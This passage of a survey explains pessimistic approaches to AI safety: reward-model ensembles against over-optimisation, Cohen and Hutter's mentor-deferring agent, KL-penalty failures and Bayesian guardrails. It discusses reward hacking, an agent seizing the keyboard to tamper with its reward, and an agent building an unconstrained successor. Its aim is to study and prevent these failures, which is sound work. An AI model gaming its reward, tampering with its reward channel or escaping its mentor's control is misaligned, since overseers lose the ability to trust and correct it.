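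Both cautious rules also have the reference-point problem from inverse reward design, because comparisons only determine the differences between scores. If model 3 added 6 points to every answer to this prompt, it would predict the same choices as before, but taking the minimum would now favour A. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

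### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth that labelled the comparisons. They fine-tuned five reward models of 44 million parameters each from the same pretrained network on the same data, changing only the random seed. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

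With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, final performance was about 30% higher with the ensembles than with the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean still led to over-optimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. Preventing over-optimisation with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

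During PPO with noisy labels, the variance of the five models' scores, a measure of their disagreement, grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. A policy that maximises the mean evidently drifts towards answers that some of the models overrate, and the penalty limits this drift.

In this experiment, however, another network served as the ground truth, and the flipped labels were random. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks, and also varied the models more. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. For each task, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring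 answers differed more than half the time.

On a task of summarising Reddit posts with best-of-n sampling, averaging five separately pretrained reward models produced summaries that a larger reward model scored above the starting model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for five reward models that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single one. Taking the lowest score did worse overall than taking the mean, which was usually the best method or close to it. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual mistakes, and pessimism added little, except with the smaller reward models on this task.

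In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues still saw quality fall while the reward score rose, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. They measured more over-optimisation with a second judge, a language model not trained on the same comparisons, than with the first. A judge trained on the same data as the reward models may share some of their errors.

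### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose a third answer about the medicines, C, is wrong but neatly laid out as a list, and all three reward models give it 8. Its mean and minimum scores are both 8 and the variance is zero, so it ranks first under every rule.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the five reward models in each ensemble rewarded the same habits, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to leave out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

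Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove an error they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble leads to the best policy as the number of models grows if the models' errors average out to zero. If the models share a bias, the ensemble leads instead to the policy that is best under the biased reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. For example, if every model overrates long answers by two points, the scores are exactly what accurate models would give if long answers really were two points better, so telling the two cases apart takes evidence from outside the ensemble.

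Afrin and Shihab also give a formula for how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they reduce the error of the mean as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. In a test with language-model judges and reward models, four were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8.

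Afrin and Shihab then compared ways of combining five reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Taking the minimum score and penalizing variance each yielded 13 correct answers, compared with 12 for the plain mean and 9 for the best single model. They found no statistically significant difference between the mean and any other way of combining the models. The test was weak because the small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, and for most problems none of the 32 answers was correct.

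Choosing models from different developers doesn't remove the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different families judged each answer, and the reward was their average score. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, then declined with further training while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, and the experiment did not test the minimum score as the reward, so a more cautious rule might have delayed the decline.

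### Caution with a single reward model

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar results from three small output layers on one shared network and from three full models. Sharing a network saves compute but loses the variety that separate pretraining provides. More recent methods try to detect unreliable scores with a single reward model.

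Some methods penalise unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike these, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. This adds about as much computation as scoring each answer a second time. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise penalises answers that are far from the starting model's and shows that this is a form of pessimism.

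Yu and colleagues tested their penalty with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter language model. On school mathematics, accuracy with the plain reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 sampled answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks unlike those the small network had trained on, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the plain reward model and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical answer worked best on these tasks, ending at 22.1%. This method suits tasks where typical answers tend to be right, but would probably do badly where the best answers are unusual.

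A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one that outputs a mean and a spread for each answer. They penalised an answer more heavily when its range of likely scores overlapped more with those of other answers. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with PPO and had a judge model compare its answers with those of GPT-4o.

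| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Minimum of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean of five with variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Sun and colleagues' model | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps but hardly improved the best result, and two of them lowered it. Sun and colleagues' model delayed the decline longer and reached a higher best result, but it did not prevent the decline either. It worked best with a penalty weight of 10. At zero it behaved much like an ordinary reward model, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

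Worst-case reasoning can also be applied to a single reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) consider all small changes to the model's last layer, within a set limit. PPO-like algorithms reinforce answers that score above their group's average and suppress those that score below it. Ono and colleagues calculate how large a change would move an answer to the other side of the average, and give less weight to answers for which a small change is enough. If the allowed change is half the size needed, the answer counts for half. In most of their tests, this method beat the alternatives, including a variance-penalised ensemble, as scored by a gold model. They restrict the changes to the last layer because the calculation for the whole network ran out of memory, so the method doesn't consider errors in the layers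 below.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the worst-case planner of inverse reward design. Its method searches for a reward model that still fits the human comparisons but scores the answers that best-of-n sampling would select with it as low as possible, relative to those of a reference policy. This takes the worst case over every reward the network can represent that fits the data, whereas an ensemble covers only a handful. On the Reddit task, the method raised the share of summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%, and it also allowed training with PPO without a KL penalty. However, its guarantee holds only for policies whose answers the comparison data covers, and over-optimisation tends to lead policies away from such answers.

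### Five networks in place of a posterior

Alice's robot remained uncertain about lava because its posterior included every reward function that fitted her choice at the test site. A few trained networks are a much poorer substitute for that posterior, but part of the argument still applies. Where the human comparisons don't determine a score and it depends on the random seed instead, the networks give different scores, and their disagreement is a warning that the score is uncertain. Averaging the scores also cancels errors that differ between networks.

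Agreement between the networks is much less informative than disagreement. When human comparisons give no information about some kind of answer, a true posterior would stay as wide as the prior. But each network still extrapolates a score, and networks with similar pretraining and data tend to extrapolate in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that their ensembles failed for this reason, because training pushes the policy's answers far from the human data. Sun and colleagues found that five-model ensembles were about as certain on legal questions, mathematics, Chinese and Japanese as on the ordinary chat they had trained on. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ensembles with other ways of estimating reward uncertainty, found that the network's size and starting model mattered most.

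Five reward models may also be too few to capture an unlikely but serious risk. Suppose a correct posterior gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that some kind of answer is disastrous. Even five independent draws from that posterior would include the hypothesis only 23% of the time, and it would take 59 draws to include it 95% of the time. Having only five scores also makes the variance penalty imprecise. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five scores has a typical error of about 71%.

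Bayes' rule alone doesn't justify pessimism. If the average score were the true posterior mean, a policy could maximise it and the true reward would still match the score on average, because the mean would already allow for the chance of error. Hahami and colleagues show that one standard Bayesian treatment of uncertain rewards raises them above the mean. They get the cautious formula only by adding an imaginary adversary who can shift the distribution towards low rewards, with a penalty for doing so. In language-model training, the search for high scores acts much like that adversary, since it finds whatever the networks overrate. Pessimism therefore compensates for a faulty posterior, and the right amount depends on how faulty the posterior is, which can't be determined from the networks' scores.

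People can supply the missing evidence by comparing answers from the partly trained policy. Using the posterior's uncertainty to choose questions helped in active inverse reward design. But Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier experiment with language reward models in which choosing comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

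## The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

Five reward models can all miss an unlikely but serious danger. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) studied what caution could guarantee for an agent with a complete posterior and unlimited computing power. Their agent is uncertain about the whole world, including its rewards, and its designers don't have to list the disasters it should avoid. When it can't find a safe enough plan, it defers to a mentor, which may be a human or a trusted policy.

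Each hypothesis of Cohen and Hutter's agent is a world-model, a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on everything that has happened so far. The rule uses the whole history because Cohen and Hutter don't assume that the world is an MDP with states the agent can revisit. A real garden never looks exactly the same twice, and a plank that was safe last week may not be safe after rain. The agent starts with prior weights over a possibly infinite list of world-models and updates them by Bayes' rule.

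### Planning for the most probable worlds

The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds a set share, the pessimism level. Cohen and Hutter write this as β, but it has nothing to do with the designer rationality in inverse reward design. The agent then applies worst-case planning to its policies π over the kept world-models ν:

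chosen policy = argmax over π of (min over kept ν of V(π, ν))

V is the expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the garden robot has four world-models:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the plank | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plank firm | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Plank loose | 30% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Plank rotten | 8% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bridge unsound | 2% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

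At a pessimism level of 50%, the robot keeps only the first model and takes the plank. At 80% it keeps the first two, so the plank's lowest value is 0.5 and the robot takes the bridge. At 99% it keeps all four and still takes the bridge, because the bridge's lowest value is 0.2 and the plank's is 0.1. A robot that averaged over the four models would take the plank, which averages 0.72 compared with 0.59 for the bridge.

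A world-model whose weight is greater than 1 minus the pessimism level is always included, because the other models' combined weight falls short of the required share. For example, a model with a 5% weight is included at any pessimism level above 95%.

### When the agent asks

At a pessimism level of 80%, the robot never uses the plank, so it never finds out whether the plank is firm. The same happens with almost any untried action, because some plausible world-model usually predicts a bad outcome. Cohen and Hutter therefore leave the exploring to the mentor. The agent keeps a second posterior over models of the mentor's behavior and updates it only on steps where the mentor acted.

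At each step, the agent samples one mentor-model and one world-model from its posteriors and calculates the value that this mentor would achieve in this world. It compares the result with its own pessimistic value, the lowest value of its chosen policy over the kept models. It asks the mentor to act if the mentor's value is higher by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

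Suppose the robot with a pessimism level of 80% is sure that the mentor would use the plank. The robot's pessimistic value is 0.6, and 62% of the time it draws a world in which the plank is worth 0.9. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, it is smaller than the 0.3 gap between these values in 15% of those draws, so the robot asks the mentor on about 9% of all steps. Each dry crossing by the mentor raises the weight of the firm-plank model, and once that weight exceeds 80%, the robot uses the plank without asking.

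### What the agent achieves in the limit

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's true policy is among its mentor-models. They also assume that the agent's rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. The agent considers a reward of zero possible but never gets one, so its pessimistic value is zero only a finite number of times.

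Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is in the limit at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. With experience, the kept world-models come to predict accurately the consequences of what the agent and the mentor actually do. If the mentor's way of acting were still better, the agent would keep asking, learn to predict the consequences of acting that way, and then adopt it.

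The comparison starts from whatever situation the agent is already in. If the robot has wrecked the bridge, it only has to do as well from then on as the mentor would do without a bridge. Cohen and Hutter also give no bound on how long any of this takes. They point out that nobody can bound the total reward an agent loses while learning in a fully general environment, because it may contain traps the agent can't escape.

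### Events that have never happened

The safety result covers any event that an action can bring about, such as the robot setting fire to the shed. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. They only need an upper limit on the computation needed to recognise the event, so that they can make the class of world-models rich enough.

The proof relies on an imaginary world that matches the true one until the robot sets fire to the shed. From then on, the imaginary world gives zero reward forever.

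Until there is a fire, both world-models make the same predictions. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step, so the ratio between their weights never changes and experience can't rule out the twin. If the twin is among the kept models, any plan that starts with setting the fire has a lowest value of zero. The agent then takes a plan with a positive lowest value if there is one and otherwise asks the mentor, so it doesn't start the first fire in either case.

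The twin remains among the kept models as long as its weight is greater than 1 minus the pessimism level. Its weight can fall by chance, but it moves in step with the true world's weight, which rarely falls far. The probability that the true world's weight ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. This gives the bound:

P(the agent is the first to cause the event) ≤ (1 − pessimism level) / (prior weight of the twin)

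Cohen and Hutter write the denominator as the true world's prior weight times a constant for the event. In their proof, that constant is the ratio of the twin's weight to the true world's, so the denominator equals the twin's weight.

If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million, a bound of 1% requires a pessimism level of 1 − 10⁻⁸, or 99.999999%. At pessimism levels of 95% and 99%, the formula gives bounds of 50,000 and 10,000, which guarantee nothing because no probability exceeds 1. One in a million is also a high estimate of the twin's prior weight. Under the usual prior, which halves with each extra bit in a world-model's program, that weight corresponds to a program of only 20 bits, and a realistic model of a garden would be far longer.

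Cohen and Hutter reply that the low prior weight matters less than it appears to. The mentor could make all the decisions for a while, and the agent could then start with the resulting posterior as its prior, which might give the true world a large weight. This helps only up to a point, because the ratio of the twin's weight to the true world's stays the same. Suppose the true world starts with a weight of one in a thousand and the twin with one in a million. Once the true world has nearly all the weight, the twin has about one in a thousand, and a 1% bound still requires a pessimism level of 99.999%.

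In the forum post that introduces the work, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen writes that the more complex an event is, the more pessimism it takes to prevent it. Cohen also finds it unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it was safe.

### Flipping coins with the mentor

The event can also be that the agent takes an action the mentor would never take. If the agent's world-models are rich enough to represent such an action, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes one. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and found a simple example in which it doesn't.

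Each step offers a choice between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half at every pessimism level. An observer who keeps count will eventually be 99% sure that the choices are biased towards heads, but would probably never become that sure if the mentor made every choice.

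In this example the agent improves on its mentor and does no harm, but the example also shows a gap in the safety theorem. The observer becoming 99% sure is itself an unprecedented event, and it is certain to happen. If the world-models are rich enough to include its twin, a very pessimistic agent probably won't take the action that makes the observer 99% sure, so the mentor will. The theorem only covers who takes the last step. An agent can create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor completes something the mentor would have been unlikely to cause alone.

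Cohen's post offers a partial answer by counting an action that will probably cause the disaster later as an event in its own right. That event happens as soon as the agent acts, so the theorem applies to it, as long as the event isn't too complex for the class of world-models.

### Harmless novelty and the reasons to accept the cost

The twin argument works for any event, good or bad. In another twin world, reward is zero forever once the robot waters the roses for the first time, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot won't water them until the mentor has. One commenter on Cohen's post called the agent a conservative that "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance". If the shed catches fire and only an unprecedented action would save it, the robot has to wait for the mentor.

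A designer might therefore prefer simply to imitate the mentor. In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter argue that the pessimistic agent should do better than many mentors, though they can't prove it for complex environments. An agent with a pessimism level of 99% should exploit any pattern that is more than 99% likely to be real, and they hesitantly suggest that people overlook such patterns "very often". But far fewer patterns are certain enough for an agent with a pessimism level of 99.999999% to exploit.

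The appendix also describes an agent that might tamper with its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward at a keyboard. The agent has two world-models that fit its experience. In the first, the reward depends on the operator's satisfaction, and in the second, it depends on the number typed. An agent that maximises expected return may find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard and see what happens. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models gives this plan a low value, because seizing the keyboard wouldn't satisfy the operator. Cohen's post suggests that this would take much less pessimism than the theorem needs. However, the argument depends on the agent giving the first model enough weight, and Cohen and Hutter recommend taking the danger more seriously than the reassurance.

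Nobody could run the agent except in the simplest worlds. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating it evaluates every possible future up to a horizon. With γ at 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even if only four combinations of action, observation and reward were possible at each step, there would be about 10²⁷⁶ futures to evaluate. Cohen proposes replacing the minimum over world-models with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan goes badly. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model does something similar for rewards alone. Another way to reduce the computation is to use pessimism only to veto single actions and leave the planning to an ordinary agent.

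### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers use the KL penalty to keep a language model close to the human behaviour that its starting model learned to predict. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail even if the people the model learned from would never do anything dangerous.

Part of the problem is that KL divergences don't behave like distances. Suppose people never press a certain button, but an imitator trained on their behaviour presses it with probability 1%, and so does the agent. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's is about 0.01. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

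The paper's main theorem uses the twin argument to show a problem for the designer. For every model of how people behave, another model is identical until some unprecedented event and maximises the reward from then on. An imitator that uses Bayes' rule can't rule out this second model before the event, so it assigns some probability to reward maximisation afterwards, and more if the event and the reward are simple to describe. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to maximising reward, and the length of that description limits its KL divergence from the imitator.

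This limit doesn't depend on how careful the people were or how much data the imitator had. More data helps only because the simple events occur as it is collected, so the remaining ones take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Its KL budget for the whole conversation was fixed at 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence when calculated with natural logarithms).

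With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original model also assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same with moderate success. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

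Roughly speaking, a budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt as its normal behaviour something the imitator would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the imitator must have overestimated how often this happens. With the same total budget of 20 nats, the share of empty replies rose as conversations got longer, although the divergence per word fell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

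The result is bad teaching, not a catastrophe, and it supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it earns the most reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose staying close to a pessimistic imitator instead. Suppose one plausible model of a person gives the actions left, right and jump probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action (50%, 30% and 0%) and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the true model is among those it considers, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent is therefore at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator.

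The prior weight causes the same difficulty here as in the theorem on unprecedented events. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million, the imitator has to consider models down to a relative weight of about 10⁻⁸ to be 99% sure of never dropping the true one. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator. They hesitate to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. They have good reason to hesitate, given the reward-model ensembles whose members all rewarded lists and long summaries.

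### Golden Handcuffs

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) maximises ordinary expected return instead of planning for the worst case. Its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. Its caution comes from the prior, which is close to what Filan recommended as an alternative to the worst-case planner in inverse reward design.

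A mentor takes over whenever the expected return of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower. If a plan has probability p of leading to a reward of −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. If L is 1,999, a mentor therefore takes over whenever every plan has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of that outcome.

The agent also hands control to the mentors at random times so that it can learn from them. The probability of a handover is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million, but the periods of mentor control get longer. With γ = 0.99, a period that starts around step one million lasts about 230 steps, so the mentors still make about 70% of the decisions at that point. By step one billion, their share falls to about 26%.

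Ebtekar and Cohen prove a stronger safety result than the 2020 theorem. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The result holds with certainty, and the required L doesn't depend on how complicated the world is. However, no general method can calculate K, and Ebtekar and Cohen don't give a value for C, so a designer can't tell whether a given L is large enough.

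They also give the convergence rate that the 2020 agent lacked. Among the first T steps, the number on which the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows little faster than T^(2/3). But the bound is vacuous for realistic numbers of steps. It limits a sum of squared shortfalls that can't exceed T anyway, and when L is 1,999, one of its terms, 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), is by itself larger than T for roughly the first 10²² steps.

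Like its predecessor, the agent isn't computable and avoids harmless novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen note that it will never be the first to reach a simple outcome that requires more skill than any of its mentors has. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these are safe. Even a careful mentor takes over a situation that other policies have shaped, and by then the agent might have built a successor that has no handcuffs and that the mentor can't stop.

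*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what happens when a trained network replaces the ideal predictor. The network is guaranteed to make the same decision about deferring as the ideal predictor only if the ideal value is more than (L + 1)b from the threshold, where b bounds the error in the predicted probabilities. With L at 1,999 and b at 0.001, this margin is 2. The agent could ensure it never misses a handover by raising its threshold by this margin, from −1 to 1, but 1 is the highest possible value, so the agent would always defer.

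The errors may also be largest in rare situations. If the training data reaches a situation with probability 1 in 1,000, the KL error from there on can be up to 1,000 times the limit for a whole episode. The network can also fail even if it defers at the right moments. Suwandi describes two equally likely worlds and two actions, each of which pays 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Neither the ideal agent nor the approximate one defers, but a tiny prediction error can lead them to choose different actions. In one of the worlds, the approximate agent then always fails where the ideal one always succeeds.

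### Asking for help without a posterior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that a Bayesian agent needs a prior that includes the true world, or something close to it, and must be able to compute its posterior. Their agent relies instead on the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there would be. They assume the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

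The agent aims to keep its overall probability of avoiding catastrophe close to the mentor's. This is much stricter than keeping the average risk per step low, because small risks add up over a run.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that even with similarity, an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They then give an algorithm that works if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

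In that model, the agent is compared with the mentor on every input the agent meets, so the comparison doesn't count harm the agent does by steering itself into worse situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to MDPs in which some actions have permanent effects. There, the total reward lost and the number of questions the agent asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps. This guarantee is weaker than one in which total risk falls to zero.

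Neither result requires a model of the world, but both depend on the assumption about similarity. If the robot's sensors can't distinguish a wet plank from a dry one, the robot may cross in the rain, copying a mentor who would only have crossed in dry weather.

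## Blocking actions by their worst plausible probability of harm

A pessimistic agent has to evaluate whole plans under every plausible world-model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use pessimism only to check individual actions. An ordinary agent proposes one action at a time, and a guardrail, which is a kind of shield, blocks the action if its probability of causing harm is too high under any plausible theory of the world.

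The designers first define harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. The "oracle" in the title is a component that has the exact posterior over theories and can calculate the probability of harm under each one. The risk limit here applies to a single action.

### Three theories about a plank

Suppose the garden robot proposes to cross the plank, and harm means falling into the ditch. The guardrail initially gave three theories equal weight and has since updated those weights using camera images of the wood.

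| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of a fall | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plank firm | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Plank loose | 8% | 9% | 0.72% |
| Plank rotten | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |

The last column adds up to 2.8%, which is the average probability of a fall. A guardrail that uses this average with a risk limit of 5% lets the robot cross. The first rule that Bengio and colleagues propose picks the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses that theory's probability of harm. Here it picks the rotten-plank theory, which gives a 60% probability of a fall, so the guardrail blocks the crossing.

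The rule picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the probability of harm that this theory predicts is provably at least as high as the true probability. This is because the true theory then has the largest weight, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

The proof needs three assumptions. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the robot's actions can't affect what it sees next. The theories must make different predictions about the data, because if firm and rotten planks looked the same, no number of images would distinguish them. And the true theory must be on the list with a positive weight. Bengio and colleagues show that the weights may never settle if the true theory is missing. Their example is a fair coin with two theories, one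 biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the theories put the probability of heads at 60% and 40%, a surplus of 12 heads gives the first theory 99% of the weight, and a later surplus of 12 tails gives the second theory just as much.

The proof also doesn't establish how much data is enough, and with less, the rule's risk estimate can change abruptly. If one percentage point of weight moved from "rotten" to "firm", the firm plank would have the largest product, and the estimate would drop from 60% to 1%.

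### When the past affects the data

A robot that chooses its own route also chooses what it observes, so its data aren't independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues let each theory predict the whole sequence of observations, and they allow different theories to make the same predictions. The true theory may then never have the highest weight. But with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never drops below δ times its prior weight, by the same bound used for the pessimistic agent.

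The guardrail therefore keeps every theory that isn't too far behind the leaders. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps one if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over kept theories i of P(harm | theory i)

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, this inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every step and action at once. In the plank example, each theory had a prior weight of one third, so any α below δ/3 meets this condition. Because the inequality covers every action, an agent can't defeat it by searching for one whose probability of harm the guardrail underestimates, provided the posterior is exact.

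| α | Theories kept | Highest probability of a fall | Decision at a 5% risk limit | Bound holds with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Firm | 1% | Allow | 70% |
| 5% | Firm, loose | 9% | Block | 85% |
| 1% | All three | 60% | Block | 97% |

With α at 10%, the guardrail is less cautious than the plain average, because it excludes the two theories that account for two thirds of the risk. A smaller α makes it more cautious. The list of kept theories is always finite, even if the guardrail starts with infinitely many. With α at 1% and the leading theory at 90%, the list can contain at most 11 theories.

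Bengio and colleagues also derive a weaker bound that doesn't require this list. It divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior weight, which gives 72% for the plank when δ is 5%. With the same products but a prior weight of 1% for the true theory, the bound would be 2,400%, which is too high to be informative.

Both bounds depend on the prior weight of the true theory, so tiny priors are as much a problem here as for the pessimistic agent. Designers don't know which theory is true, so they also have to assume a lower limit for its weight. The limit on how far that weight can fall can't be improved much. In an example by Bengio and colleagues, the true theory makes the first observation unlikely, a rival theory makes it certain, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory starts with a weight of 10% and gives that observation a probability of 5%, its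 weight drops to about 0.6% after the observation and stays there.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of "yes" features that are also on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. Individual rewards vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1.

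If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, a choice meant to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. Pulling an arm whose average equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. To stay within a risk limit of 10% per pull, an arm's average has to be at least 1.3 points below the threshold, or 2.3 points for a limit of 1%. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list therefore has to give up some reward.

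An episode lasted at most 25 pulls and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes at several risk limits. Graphs of the results show a clear pattern but don't give exact values.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the hidden list | Almost none at low risk limits, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | None at low risk limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the hidden list |
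| Kept theories, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocked almost everything |
| Kept theories, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
| Kept theories, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions began to reduce it |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

Using the worst plausible theory had no consistent advantage over using the average. But the test favoured the average, because the simulation drew each hidden list from the same prior that the guardrails used, so there was no faulty posterior for pessimism to correct. The theorem was also of little relevance to most of the settings, because each list had a prior weight of 1 in 1,024. With that weight, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.1%, and a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.005%.

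In a separate test, an agent pulled arms at random while the researchers checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. At larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

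The guardrail with access to the hidden list still allowed many explosions at a 10% limit. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 pulls at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. At 1% each, the chance is still 22%, so the limit for each action needs to be far lower than the total risk designers will accept.

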